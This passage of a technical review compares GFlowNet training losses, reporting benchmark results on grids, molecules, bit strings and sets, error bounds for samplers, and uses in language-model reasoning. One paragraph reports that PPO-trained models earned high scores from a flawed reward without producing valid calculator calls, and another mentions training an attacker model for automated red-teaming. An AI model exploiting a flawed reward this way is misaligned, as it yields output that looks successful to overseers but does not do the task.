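| Sets of 80, top-1,000 reward in thousands | 80 | 58 | 54 | 12 | 593 | 542 |
| Bit strings, 2-bit words, targets found | 60 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 12.2 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Bit strings, 4-bit words, targets found | 30 | 9.8 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 |
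| Bit strings, 6-bit words, targets found | 20 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 48.2 |
| Bit strings, 8-bit words, targets found | 15 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| Bit strings, 10-bit words, targets found | 12 | 6.8 | 19.2 | 24.4 | 20.8 | 35.2 |
| Molecules, modes | Up to 8 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 38.4 | 9.0 | 16.0 |

DB did worst of the three ordinary losses on bit strings at every word length. TB and SubTB were close except on the longest trajectories, where SubTB found almost twice as many targets, but its count there varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Scores were high with 8-bit words, probably because Whitammer and colleagues had built the targets from 8-bit blocks. A single choice can add a complete block, whereas a 6-bit or 10-bit word cuts across blocks.

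Partial rewards helped DB more than changing the loss did. On bit strings with 2-bit words, forward-looking DB found all 60 targets, while ordinary DB found fewer than one on average. But the partial reward in this task measures how far the filled positions are from the nearest target, so it gives useful information about the targets at every step. On sets, the partial rewards are exact, and few practical problems have partial rewards as good as those in these two tasks.

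On the molecule task, which is closer to practical use, partial rewards did not help the samplers find more modes. Forward-looking DB found no more modes than ordinary DB, although it raised the average reward of the best 1,000 molecules from 6.33 to 6.69. Forward-looking SubTB found fewer modes than ordinary SubTB. Chen and colleagues omit the correlations for the two forward-looking versions because, they say, citing Silva and colleagues (2025), these versions have a biased target. If so, the molecule task or its implementation must violate the conditions under which Pan and colleagues proved that forward-looking training samples correctly.

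TB found the most molecule modes of the five losses, but its rank correlation was only 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.45 over five seeds. These figures could have come from, for example, four runs at 0.42 and one at −0.58. DB had a correlation of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and SubTB had a correlation of 0.57. This reverses the 2022 order, in which TB had the highest correlation on molecules.

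The learning rates may explain part of the reversal. Whitammer and colleagues recommended a higher learning rate for log Z than for the network, but Chen and colleagues used 0.0005 for both on this task. At that rate, their optimizer takes roughly 2,000 updates to change log Z by 1, so the error from a poor starting value can persist for much of a 50,000-update run.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also ran the ordinary losses as baselines in *Partial GFlowNet*, this time including flow matching. They allowed up to 12 building blocks per molecule instead of 8, which raises the number of possible molecules above 10^24. They defined a mode as a distinct molecular scaffold (the core structure of a molecule) with a reward above 7.5. Flow matching found 17,898 modes, while DB found 10, TB found 8 and SubTB found 1.

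The evidence that flow matching, the oldest loss, leads by more than a thousandfold is weak, and such a lead would overturn the earlier results. Yu and colleagues report no error bars. They also write in their introduction that existing GFlowNets found fewer than 10 modes on this task after more than a million samples, which contradicts their figure for flow matching. They kept the hyperparameters of the original implementations, which may suit flow matching better than the other losses.

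In a smaller task, the sampler designs 14-letter RNA sequences that bind to a target. Among the ordinary losses, only TB produced any sequences with a reward above 0.95, and never more than four. The average reward of its best 100 sequences was 0.82 to 0.87 across the three targets, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for the other losses.

Yu and colleagues' timings also differ from earlier ones. A training round took 1.27 time units with flow matching, 1.40 with DB, 1.42 with TB and 10.38 with SubTB. Flow matching was the fastest, although in 2022 it had been up to five times slower than TB. SubTB took about seven times as long as DB, whereas Madan and colleagues had found little overhead. The implementation could cause such a slowdown, for example if the program processes the stretches one at a time instead of together.

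### Where detailed balance does better

DB outperformed TB most clearly on large sets. With 60 elements, the best 1,000 sets from DB had 2.5 times the average reward of those from TB, and with 80 elements the ratio was 4.9. Both differences far exceed the variation between seeds. When Chen and colleagues trained on the squared reward, DB's top reward was still 1.9 times TB's for sets of 60 and 4.3 times for sets of 80.

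Yet TB had the higher rank correlation on these sets under the original reward, at 0.996 against DB's 0.984 for sets of 80. TB may have matched the target better, while DB was too greedy. There are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 80 elements out of 100, so a correct sampler may rarely produce the very best sets. Alternatively, TB may not have learned the high-reward region. The correlation could miss this because Chen and colleagues calculated it on 1,000 sets drawn from the untrained sampler, most of which probably have ordinary rewards.

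This correlation reveals little about the best sets, as results from the paper's own method show. The method weights the forward and backward policies unequally for most of training, then returns to equal weights. With this change, TB's top reward on sets of 80 rose from 12,000 to 684,000, but its correlation stayed at 0.996. The best sets may come from early in training, when the sampler was not aiming for proportional sampling. The change also put TB ahead of DB on sets of 60 and 80, so DB's advantage depends on the training procedure as well as the loss.

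On molecules, DB's correlation was also higher and more consistent than TB's, barely varying between seeds. In that setup, a user might prefer DB for reliably following the reward distribution but would choose TB to find as many good molecules as possible.

### Results by task

The next table compares the ordinary losses without partial rewards. Grids, molecules, bit strings and sets each have more than one row because the best loss changed with the number of steps, the reward or the paper.

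| Task | Steps | Reward | Best loss | Margin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids with 4,096 cells | Up to 29 or 127 | Peaks up to 2,500 times the floor | No clear winner | Same final error; TB slightly faster than DB in four dimensions | Whitammer and colleagues |
| Grids larger than 8 × 8 | Over 15 | Peaks 40,000 times the floor | SubTB | TB missed modes | Madan and colleagues |
| Molecules | Up to 8 | High scores are rare | TB | 1.7 times the modes of SubTB, 3.8 times those of DB | Chen and colleagues |
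| Molecules | Up to 12 | High scores are rarer | Flow matching | 17,898 modes against 10 or fewer; doubtful | Yu and colleagues |
| RNA | 14 | High scores are rare | TB | Top-100 reward at least 0.12 higher | Yu and colleagues |
| Bit strings | 12 to 30 | 60 targets among 2^120 strings | TB | Up to 5 more targets than SubTB, 17 to 28 more than DB | Chen and colleagues |
| Bit strings | 60 | 60 targets among 2^120 strings | SubTB | 11 more targets than TB, 22 more than DB | Chen and colleagues |
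| Peptides | Up to 60 | Classifier score | SubTB | Reward 7% above TB, 23% above flow matching/DB | Madan and colleagues |
| Fluorescent proteins | 237 | Predicted fluorescence | SubTB | Reward 55% above TB, 3.9 times flow matching/DB | Madan and colleagues |
| Sets | 20 | Product of separate factors | DB | 7% more modes than TB, within the variation between seeds | Chen and colleagues |
| Sets | 60 | Product of separate factors | SubTB | Top reward 1.5 times DB, 3.6 times TB | Chen and colleagues |
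| Sets | 80 | Product of separate factors | DB | Top reward level with SubTB, 4.9 times TB | Chen and colleagues |

SubTB does best on most of the tasks with long trajectories, and TB does best on several of the short ones. This fits the view that TB's gradient becomes noisier as trajectories get longer. DB's results do not depend on length as simply. It did poorly on bit strings of only 12 steps but did better than TB on sets of 80.

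The structure of the reward may matter more for DB. Each element of a set multiplies the reward by the same factor whatever else the set contains, so a network can learn the flows of many states from a few examples. In a bit string, the value of a word depends on which target the other words resemble, so accurate flows are harder to learn. Testing this explanation would require varying the structure of the reward while keeping the number of steps fixed, which none of these experiments did.

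## What a small loss guarantees about the samples

Training a large network never brings the balance loss to zero everywhere. The network has far fewer parameters than the graph has states, training stops after a limited number of updates, and the batches contain only a tiny share of all trajectories. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* that the original guarantees for flow matching, DB and TB hold only at exactly zero loss. Anyone who uses a trained sampler therefore needs to know how wrong its samples can be when the loss is small but positive.

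### How small residuals add up

The DB residuals along a trajectory sum to its TB residual, so 50 steps with a residual of 0.1 each give a trajectory residual of 5. The two sides of the TB condition then differ by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, although the DB loss on each step is only 0.01. If the signs of the step residuals are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 0.1 × √50 = 0.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.

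A large trajectory residual distorts the samples only if it differs from the residuals of other trajectories. An error that is equal on all trajectories is harmless because Z absorbs it. In the solved three-object graph, for example, raising Z from 8 to 16 gives every trajectory a TB residual of 0.693, but the sampler makes the same choices as before. If one trajectory has a residual of 5 and another has a residual of 1, however, the first is exp(4), or about 55, times too likely relative to the second. This can happen even when every step in the graph has a residual of 0.1, if one trajectory has 50 steps and the other has 10.

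Small DB residuals can add up to a large sampling error, even in a graph with a single fork. Suppose the sampler chooses between two branches at s0 and has no further choices. One branch leads to object A and the other to object B, each in 50 steps counting the first, and the two objects have equal rewards. If every DB residual is +0.1 on the branch to A and −0.1 on the branch to B, the trajectory residuals are 5 and −5, and the sampler produces A about 22,000 times as often as B. The DB loss is 0.01 at every step, while the TB loss is 25 on both trajectories.

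### A bound on the sampling error

Hu and colleagues prove a general limit on how wrong the samples can be. They measure the error by the symmetric KL divergence, which is the KL divergence from the sampler's distribution over objects to the target plus the divergence in the other direction. With the loss defined as the squared residual, without their factor of 1/2, the bound is

symmetric KL ≤ c × √(coverage ratio × expected loss)

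The expected loss is the average over the training distribution. The other two quantities depend on what the loss is computed on, which is a step for DB and a complete trajectory for TB. Each such item has an expected number of occurrences on a trajectory from the sampler and on a correct trajectory, which starts from an object drawn with its target probability and follows P_B back to s0. The quantity c is the sum, over all items, of the absolute difference between these two expected numbers.

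Dividing each item's difference by c gives shares that add up to 1. The coverage ratio is the largest ratio of any item's share to its probability in the training distribution. It is large when training rarely samples an item that the sampler produces far too often or far too rarely.

For TB, c is at most 2, because the trajectory probabilities add up to 1 under both the sampler and the correct distribution. For DB, the expected occurrences of all steps add up to the expected trajectory length under each distribution, so c is at most the sum of the two expected lengths.

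The proof takes five steps:

1. The symmetric KL between distributions over objects is at most the one between distributions over trajectories, since merging the trajectories that end in the same object can only hide differences.
2. For trajectories, the divergence is the sum of (P_F(τ) − Q(τ)) × log(P_F(τ)/Q(τ)), where Q is the correct distribution. The logarithm equals the total residual along τ plus a constant.
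3. The constant cancels because the differences P_F(τ) − Q(τ) add up to zero. This is why an error shared by all trajectories does no harm.
4. Regrouping the sum by item multiplies each item's residual by the difference in its occurrences. The result is at most c times the average absolute residual, with the items weighted by their shares.
5. That average is at most the square root of the average squared residual, and the coverage ratio converts the weights to those of the training distribution.

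The untrained sampler in the three-object graph has a symmetric KL of 0.604. With on-policy training, the bound works out as follows:

| Loss | c | Coverage ratio | Expected loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB with Z and all flows at 1 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 1.083 | 2.015 |
| TB with Z = 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 3.685 | 2.036 |
| TB with Z = 8 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.570 | 0.801 |

All three rows describe the same sampler. The TB loss in the second row is more than three times the DB loss, but the bounds are almost equal. Correcting Z brings the TB bound much closer to the true error without changing the sampler's choices.

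The same holds in the larger 50-step example. With a coverage ratio of 1, the DB bound is at most 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the TB bound is at most 2 × 5 = 10. A DB loss of 0.01 and a TB loss of 25 therefore give the same guarantee, so loss values are a poor way to compare the quality of samplers trained on different losses. For the fork, c is half its maximum, about 50 for DB and 1 for TB, so both bounds are 5.0, which equals the actual symmetric KL.

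If the signs of the step residuals are random, the expected TB loss falls to 0.5 and the TB bound falls to 1.4. The DB bound stays at 10 because the DB loss squares each residual separately, which removes its sign. A sampler with a small DB loss on long trajectories can therefore be good or very bad.

### Why coverage matters

The fork bounds of 5.0 assumed that training samples both branches equally often. An on-policy program would almost never sample B, so log Z would soon adjust to balance the path to A. That path then has a residual of 0, and the path to B has a residual of −10. The expected TB loss is only 0.0045, although the sampler misses half of the target distribution. The bound remains valid because the coverage ratio is about 11,000, which raises the bound to 7.1.

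More random exploration does not always solve the problem. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) describes a GFlowNet trained with occasional random steps on a target made of separate rings. Such a sampler may keep drawing from a region it already fits well and misrepresent other high-probability regions.

Nobody can compute the coverage ratio for a large problem, because it depends on the correct distribution. The ratio also changes during training, since the training distribution usually shifts with the policy. The bound shows when a small loss is informative, but a user cannot calculate a sampler's error from it.

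### When every residual is small

Lei and colleagues avoid the coverage ratio by assuming that every residual is at most r in absolute value. Total variation is then at most 1 − exp(−2r) for TB, whatever the trajectory length, and at most 1 − exp(−2Lr) for DB and flow matching, where L is the maximum trajectory length. With r = 0.1, the bound is 0.18 for TB. For DB on 50-step trajectories, it is 0.99995, which is barely a constraint because total variation can't exceed 1.

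No one can check every trajectory, so Lei and colleagues also derive a test from samples. It takes m trajectories from the correct distribution and n from the sampler. If all their TB residuals are at most r in size, then with confidence 1 − 2α

total variation ≤ exp(2r) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

With r = 0.1, 1,000 trajectories of each kind and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.23. The formula does not depend on the number of objects. But the test needs samples from the target distribution, which the GFlowNet is supposed to supply. Lei and colleagues therefore apply it to a stored set of high-reward objects found during training. The guarantee then covers the relative frequencies within that set, and extends to the whole distribution only if the set contains nearly all the reward and Z matches it.

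A sampler can have a large loss and still be nearly correct. Lei and colleagues consider a tree whose finished objects all have a reward of 1, except one with a tiny reward. The sampler is correct for these rewards, and then the tiny reward is raised to 1. If the tree has 1,024 objects and the old reward was one millionth, the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the new target is only about 0.001. The TB loss on the path to the changed object is 191, however, and one such trajectory in a batch can dominate an update.

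Their remedy is to add the same positive amount to both sides of the TB condition for that trajectory. Adding 0.58 here caps the loss at 1. This loosens the guarantee, because the sampler can now be further from the true reward while the loss stays small.

### Where a local error does most harm

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, examine how an error at one state spreads. They start with a balanced network, add an excess flow δ to one state, and pass the excess on to the states and objects below it. Total variation from the target then lies between two limits:

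- δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − the target probability of all objects below the state)
- δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − the target probability of the least likely object below the state)

In the three-object graph, an excess of 2 at state a puts the error between 0.125 and 0.175. The error is 0.125 if the excess splits between x and y in proportion to their rewards, and 0.175 if it all goes to x.

da Silva and colleagues conclude that imbalances near the start can do more damage than those near the end. This is not true of an excess of fixed size, since sending all of it to one object gives that object's upper limit directly. It is true of residuals, which measure relative error, because a given residual corresponds to a larger excess where the flow is larger. Take a binary tree with ten steps and 1,024 equally rewarded objects, in which one step has a residual of 0.1 and all the others have zero. If that step leaves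 s0, total variation is 0.025. If it is one of the last steps, total variation is 0.0001. Training also visits each first step far more often than each last one, so the expected loss already reflects much of this difference.

On this basis, da Silva and colleagues propose a weighted DB loss, which divides each step's loss by the number of objects still reachable after it. Their stated aim is to stop any one part of the trajectory from dominating the loss, though giving early steps less weight seems backwards if early errors do more harm. On evolutionary trees and sets, where early steps dominated the ordinary DB loss, the weighted loss reached a low total variation faster. On sequences and grids, the two were about equal. The weighting may also speed up DB's credit assignment, as extra weight on final steps seemed to do for Tiapkin and colleagues.

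### Errors that more training cannot remove

Training settles where the gradient of the expected loss is zero, but the loss can still be positive there. da Silva and colleagues give an example with graph neural networks, which many GFlowNets use when the objects are graphs. These networks compute a description of each node from its neighbours, so different nodes can get identical descriptions. The policy must then give the same probability to two different steps.

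Suppose s0 offers only two such steps, which lead to objects with rewards 4 and 8. The sampler has to choose each with probability 1/2, although the correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, so training can adjust only Z. The average TB loss is lowest at Z = 11.3, where the residuals are +0.347 and −0.347. A small increase in Z raises one squared residual as much as it lowers the other, so the gradient is zero. Giving the policy a description of each possible next state solves the problem. In experiments with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, this change allowed accurate sampling, while the standard network stayed at an even split throughout training.

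Hu and colleagues turn this observation into a general result. At any setting of the parameters, they divide the residuals into a part that a small parameter change could remove and a remainder that no small change affects. The gradient contains no information about the remainder. If ε is the largest root-mean-square size the remainder can have over the allowed parameter settings, then

symmetric KL ≤ c × (√(coverage ratio) × ε + K × size of the gradient)

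K depends on how much the residuals change with the parameters. In the example with rewards 4 and 8, the gradient is zero, ε is 0.347 and c is 1/3. If training visits both steps equally often, the coverage ratio is 1. The bound is then 0.116, which equals the sampler's symmetric KL.

If a table stores an independent number for every flow and every choice, ε is zero, because some small change in the entries always shrinks all the residuals in the same proportion. If coverage and K are also finite, a zero gradient implies a correct sampler, so a table trained with flow matching, DB or TB cannot get stuck at a wrong solution. For a neural network, ε measures what the architecture cannot correct from its current settings. Its size depends on the network and the loss, and no one has a general way to calculate it.

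Hu and colleagues extend these results to SubTB. Their proof divides each trajectory into non-overlapping blocks, because overlapping stretches would count the same step many times. For 50-step trajectories in blocks of ten steps, c is at most 10. If every step residual is 0.1 with the same sign, each block has a residual of 1, and the bound is again 10 when the coverage ratio is 1. But SubTB trains on stretches of every length, so the blocks used in the proof receive only part of the weight, which raises the coverage ratio by an amount that depends on λ.

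### Convergence rates and sample counts

The same analysis gives a rate of convergence. After T updates with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the expected loss is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the expected symmetric KL is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). Making a hundred times as many updates reduces the 1/√T term by a factor of ten but leaves the ε term unchanged.

These rates apply to flow matching, DB, SubTB and TB. But the constants can differ greatly, and the theory does not calculate them for real problems, so it does not predict which loss trains fastest and cannot confirm or refute the benchmark rankings.

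The proofs also need conditions that may fail in a large network:

- The training distribution must keep covering the items on which the sampler is wrong.
- The gradient must change smoothly as the parameters change.
- Every direction in parameter space that affects the residuals must affect them by at least some fixed minimum. A direction with almost no effect makes K enormous.
- If the training distribution follows the policy, its shifts must not undo the progress that each update makes.
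- If a separate criterion trains P_B, the changes to P_B must die away. Changes that shrink in proportion to 1/t^1.5, where t counts the updates, are enough to preserve the rates.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage, the response of the residuals and the shifts during training need checking in practice, especially with neural networks.

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) derives upper limits on the smallest squared gradient during training for two losses that people rarely use. The limit falls as 1/√T for flow matching but only as 1/T^(1/3) for DB. Yu's flow matching loss squares the difference between the flows, and the DB loss squares their ratio minus 1. When the ratio is 1,000, this DB loss is about 998,000, while the usual squared logarithm is about 48. The slower rate comes from such extreme ratios, which occur when backward probabilities are small, so we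 can infer little from it about ordinary DB.

Yu also estimates how many trajectories training needs. For TB, the number is proportional to the largest ratio of a trajectory's target probability to its probability in the training distribution, divided by the square of the desired accuracy. In the fork example, this largest ratio is about 11,000 for on-policy training, the same as Hu and colleagues' coverage ratio. The theorem does not define accuracy as a distance between the sampler's distribution and the target, so the count is probably how many trajectories are enough to estimate a quantity such as the loss, not to train a good sampler.

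A second theorem does use total variation. The number of trajectories it requires grows with the number of states times the maximum trajectory length, and with the inverse square of the permitted error. Building 120-bit strings one bit at a time involves about 2.7 × 10^36 states, so the required number is too large to be a practical training budget. Useful samplers for such problems depend on generalizing from a tiny share of the states.

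The theorem also assumes that the error along a trajectory grows with the square root of its length, as in the random-sign case. Another of Yu's results allows the error to grow exponentially with length, as it does when residuals share a sign. Neither result establishes which case applies to a trained network, so that has to be tested empirically.

### Checking the samples directly

Even a sampler with zero loss can draw from the wrong distribution if the program enforces the wrong condition at the end of a trajectory. Forward-looking training requires the learned part of the flow, F~(x), to equal 1 at every finished object. Da Silva and colleagues prove that if a program doesn't fix F~(x) at 1, a sampler with zero loss produces x in proportion to R(x) × F~(x). In the three-object graph, if F~ were 2 at z and 1 at the other two objects, z would have a probability of 10/13 instead of 5/8.

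They believe some experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues omitted this constraint. Its omission would explain the bias Chen and colleagues mentioned without contradicting Pan and colleagues' proof. But if the code that produced the high mode counts and top rewards of forward-looking samplers left F~(x) free, those results are in doubt.

Da Silva and colleagues showed how easily the usual scores miss such an error by training samplers on sets and bags without the constraint. These samplers found more modes than TB and had higher top rewards, even though TB sampled correctly and they did not. They also scored 100% on a common accuracy measure, which compares the average reward of the samples with its target and caps the result at 100%. TB scored 94% on sets and 81% on bags.

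Their alternative score, flow consistency in subgraphs, measures the distribution itself. It picks small random groups of finished objects, rescales the sampler's probabilities and the rewards within each group so that each set of values adds up to 1, and averages the total variation between the two sets across groups. The rescaling removes the need to know Z. The score's rank correlation with the exact total variation was 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and it took up to a thousand times less computation.

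## The losses in language models that sample chains of reasoning

The Explainer in Scientist AI proposes unobserved statements that could help explain something. Its closest existing counterparts are language models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) treats this reasoning, the chain of thought, as hidden text that connects a question to its answer. A GFlowNet samples the chain, and its reward is the joint probability that a fixed language model gives to the question, chain and answer. A correct sampler therefore draws chains from their posterior given the question and answer.

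Suppose the fixed model writes one of two chains for a question, each with probability 1/2. After the first chain it gives the right answer with probability 0.8, and after the second with probability 0.2. If we leave out the probability of the question, which is the same for both chains, the rewards are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Their sum, 0.5, is the normalizing constant and the total probability of the right answer, so a correct sampler writes the first chain 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the time. Each question has its own normalizing constant, so a single learned Z isn't enough for all of them.

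The model generates text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so P_B is always 1. This makes flow matching and DB the same loss. The remaining choice is how much text each check covers.

The match with the Explainer is incomplete if the order of the statements doesn't matter. A set of five statements can appear in 120 orders, so the sampler would produce it too often unless the reward corrected for the number of orders or the sampler built sets with a suitable P_B.

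### The stop probability as a state flow

A chain of thought can end after any token, so every prefix (the text written so far) is also a possible finished object. Deleu and colleagues had earlier used this property for causal graphs. Hu, Jain and colleagues apply it to SubTB, so the network needs no separate output for the state flow.

Let R(i) be the reward if the text ends after i tokens, stop(i) the probability that the sampler ends it there, and P(i→j) the product of the token probabilities between positions i and j. The loss follows in three steps:

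1. Since P_B is 1, sub-trajectory balance requires F(i) × P(i→j) = F(j).
2. The flow that stops at position i must equal the reward there, so F(i) × stop(i) = R(i).
3. Replacing each F(i) in the first equation with R(i)/stop(i) leaves only rewards and the sampler's own probabilities.

The loss for one text is the sum, over all pairs of positions i < j, of

[log (R(i) × P(i→j) × stop(j) / (R(j) × stop(i)))]²

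All pairs have equal weight, as in SubTB with λ = 1. As an example, take a sampler that can write at most two tokens and has only one token to choose from at each position:

| Text so far | Reward if it ends here | Correct stop probability | Reward ÷ stop probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1/8 | 8 |
| One token | 2 | 2/7 | 7 |
| Two tokens | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last column gives the state flows. Of the 8 units at the start, 1 stops and 7 continue. Of those 7, 2 stop and 5 reach the end.

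This loss can also give credit to individual parts of a chain. The sampler starts as a copy of the fixed model, so at first the token probabilities in the policy and the reward cancel. If the stop probabilities at two positions are also equal, the residual between them is the logarithm of the answer's probability at the earlier position divided by its probability at the later one. Suppose the answer has probability 0.2 before and after the first sentence, and 0.6 after the second and third. The residual is log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for the second sentence and zero for the other two. TB would apply a single residual to all three sentences. However, this loss requires the fixed model to evaluate the answer after every prefix, while TB needs only the reward of the finished chain.

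### First results, on models of up to 6 billion parameters

Hu, Jain and colleagues tested the method on models that are small by current standards. In the arithmetic task, the model added and subtracted integers with a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time, so it had to plan the intermediate steps. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers, all with three or four numbers. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

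| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximizes reward, produced chains that earned high rewards but did not contain valid calls to the calculator, because the fixed model's scores were a poor measure of reasoning quality. Hu, Jain and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution made the GFlowNet less vulnerable to this flaw in the reward.

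In another task, the model classified sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective. It sampled ten explanations for each sentence and took a majority vote over the answers. With 10 labelled examples, its accuracy was 71.4%, against 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.7%. The third task was to fill in the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story. GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning.

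These results support sampling from the posterior over chains. But the main comparisons do not include another balance loss, so the results do not show whether SubTB was a better choice than TB.

### Samplers that do not stop

In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) compared the two losses by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on several short-text tasks. In one task, the model completed molecules written as strings of up to ten tokens. With the stop-anywhere form of SubTB, only 33% of the molecules were valid, compared with 99.8% with TB. Their counts imply that about 84% of the SubTB samples ran to the ten-token limit, and that only a fifth of those were valid. All the shorter samples were valid.

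The same thing happened with ordinary sentences. Given three words to use in a sentence, the SubTB model always wrote the maximum of 20 tokens. In a protein task, its sequences averaged 49.3 amino acids, against 17.4 for TB.

Wang and colleagues blame the overlapping checks. A ten-token text has 55 stretches, and each position's stop probability appears in ten of them. Each check requires a different relation between the stop probabilities at its two ends. When prefixes have similar rewards, the rewards give little guidance, and training can reduce many residuals at once by changing the stop probabilities instead of choosing better tokens. Wang and colleagues call this termination drift. Sparse rewards can't be the whole cause, because the reward in the sentence task also measured the quality of each prefix.

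The measurements also suggest a more specific problem at the length limit. In a task where the model writes arithmetic expressions equal to 24, with at most nine tokens, the average log-probability of stopping under SubTB was −79.6 at nine tokens but −1.06 at seven. If stopping were unlikely in general, its log-probability should have been very low at seven tokens too.

The two-token example shows how this could happen. Suppose the program forces the text to end after two tokens, but the loss still uses the network's own stop probability there. If the network sets that probability to 1/10 instead of 1, the implied flow at the end is 5 ÷ 1/10 = 50, and the flows before it become 52 and 53. Every SubTB check can then have zero loss, yet the sampler writes the two-token text with probability 50/53, or 94%, instead of 62.5%. The text has no later position where a check could expose the false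 flow. TB can also reach zero loss this way, but only if Z rises from 8 to 53, so a learned Z that starts low and changes slowly offers some protection.

This explanation is consistent with the result of one repair that Wang and colleagues tested. They kept only the SubTB checks that start at the beginning of the text and added a learned Z. The share of correct expressions rose from 23% to 99.9%, and the log-probability of stopping rose to −0.07. Since they made both changes together, the test cannot separate the effect of the overlapping checks from that of the missing Z.

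In either case, the version of SubTB that failed uses stop probabilities in place of flows. Madan and colleagues instead trained a separate output for the state flow, and SubTB gave the best results on their peptide task.

### Rooted checks and a more varied replay buffer

The full remedy, RapTB, keeps TB on the finished text and adds a second loss with a weight of 0.25. The second loss has three features:

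- All its checks start at the beginning of the text, so a text of n tokens has n checks instead of n(n + 1)/2.
- It raises each prefix's task reward towards the best one found later in the same text. A prefix that leads to a correct expression thus gets credit before the expression is complete.
- It does not change the stop probabilities. Only the TB part trains those.

The second feature introduces a bias because a prefix can have a low reward of its own and still lead to a good text. The second loss is therefore generally positive even for a correct sampler. Wang and colleagues prove that at the minimum of the combined loss, the TB loss is no larger than the weighted second loss of a correct sampler. This guarantee can be weak, because they typically give the task score a weight of 50 in the log-reward, and a single early prefix of a successful text can then contribute up to 0.25 × 50²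 = 625 before averaging.

They also changed the replay buffer. The standard buffer keeps the texts with the highest rewards, which can fill it with near-copies. The new scheme, SubM, selects texts one at a time based on their reward, how well they represent texts not yet covered, and variety in length.

The task with expressions equal to 24 is useful for separating the effects of the loss and the buffer because all correct solutions are known. This table gives the number of distinct correct expressions among 6,400 samples, averaged over three runs, with the share of correct samples in brackets:

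| Replay buffer | TB | SubTB | RapTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rewards | 5 (100%) | 325 (23%) | 247 (99%) |
| SubM | 642 (99.6%) | 331 (6%) | 1,337 (99%) |
| Drawn from all correct solutions | 5,198 (92%) | 36 (0.6%) | 5,221 (95%) |

With the standard buffer, TB found almost only the same five expressions. Changing the buffer helped TB more than changing the loss did, though RapTB with SubM found twice as many expressions as TB with SubM. When the buffer contained examples from the whole solution set, TB and RapTB were almost equal, so much of TB's apparent weakness in this task came from poor exploration. In that setting, the rooted SubTB loss with a learned Z covered 73% of the measured maximum and TB covered 81%, so rooted checks alone do not explain RapTB's results.

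The molecule results are similar. With the standard buffer, the average drug-likeness score was 0.717 for TB and 0.740 for RapTB, but with SubM the scores were 0.842 and 0.844. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit to 15 tokens, only 1.3% of TB's valid molecules had 11 or more tokens, compared with 57% of RapTB's. They did not test TB with SubM at this limit. The preference for short strings is not necessarily an error, because the reward includes the text's probability under a reference model, which usually falls as texts get longer.

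The problem with SubTB persisted in larger models. SubTB's share of valid molecules was 31% with 3 billion parameters, 39% with 8 billion and 80% with 32 billion, while RapTB's stayed above 99%. The largest model came from a different family, so the improvement may not be due to size alone.

### Whole-trajectory training at scale

TB avoids these conflicts because it uses the stop probability only where the text ends. It also needs no reward for unfinished texts, which is convenient when a program can check only the final answer. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) used TB to spread the training of language models over many processors.

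Ordinary on-policy training alternates between generating responses and updating the model, so part of the hardware often sits idle. Bartoldson and colleagues run the two jobs at the same time on separate processors. Several "searcher" processors use slightly outdated copies of the model to add responses to a shared buffer, while a "trainer" processor updates the current model from that buffer. The searchers periodically receive the new version. This works with TB because TB can train off-policy.

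The reward of a response is its probability under the original model times exp(score/β), so a smaller β gives the score more influence. Training uses one of the batch methods described earlier, which replaces the learned log Z with an average over several responses to the same prompt.

On grade-school mathematics problems with a model of about 1 billion parameters, this was nearly 50 times as fast as VinePPO, the only baseline with similar accuracy. It was also 1.5 times as fast as an asynchronous version of DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and 1.8% more accurate. The tests always took the most probable next token, so they measured whether the model's preferred answer was correct, which is weak evidence of whether it samples chains in the right proportions.

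Some of the speed came from additional hardware. In automated red-teaming, where one model writes prompts that may elicit harmful output from another, training a GPT-2 attacker took 1.7 hours on four processors (6.8 processor-hours) instead of 11.9 hours on one. With a larger attacker, eight processors cut the time from 37.4 to 5.7 hours but used more processor-hours in total (45.6). The GPT-2 run also produced less varied prompts than the single-processor baseline, with an average distance between prompts of 0.42 instead of 0.65. Using 64 processors raised the distance to 0.49.

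Asynchronous TB tolerates outdated samples but seems to need a steady supply of recent ones. In a summarization task, the trained model's win rate, as judged by a separate reward model, was 0.67 when 40% of the training queries used recent responses, 0.82 when 50% did, and 0.80 when 60% did.

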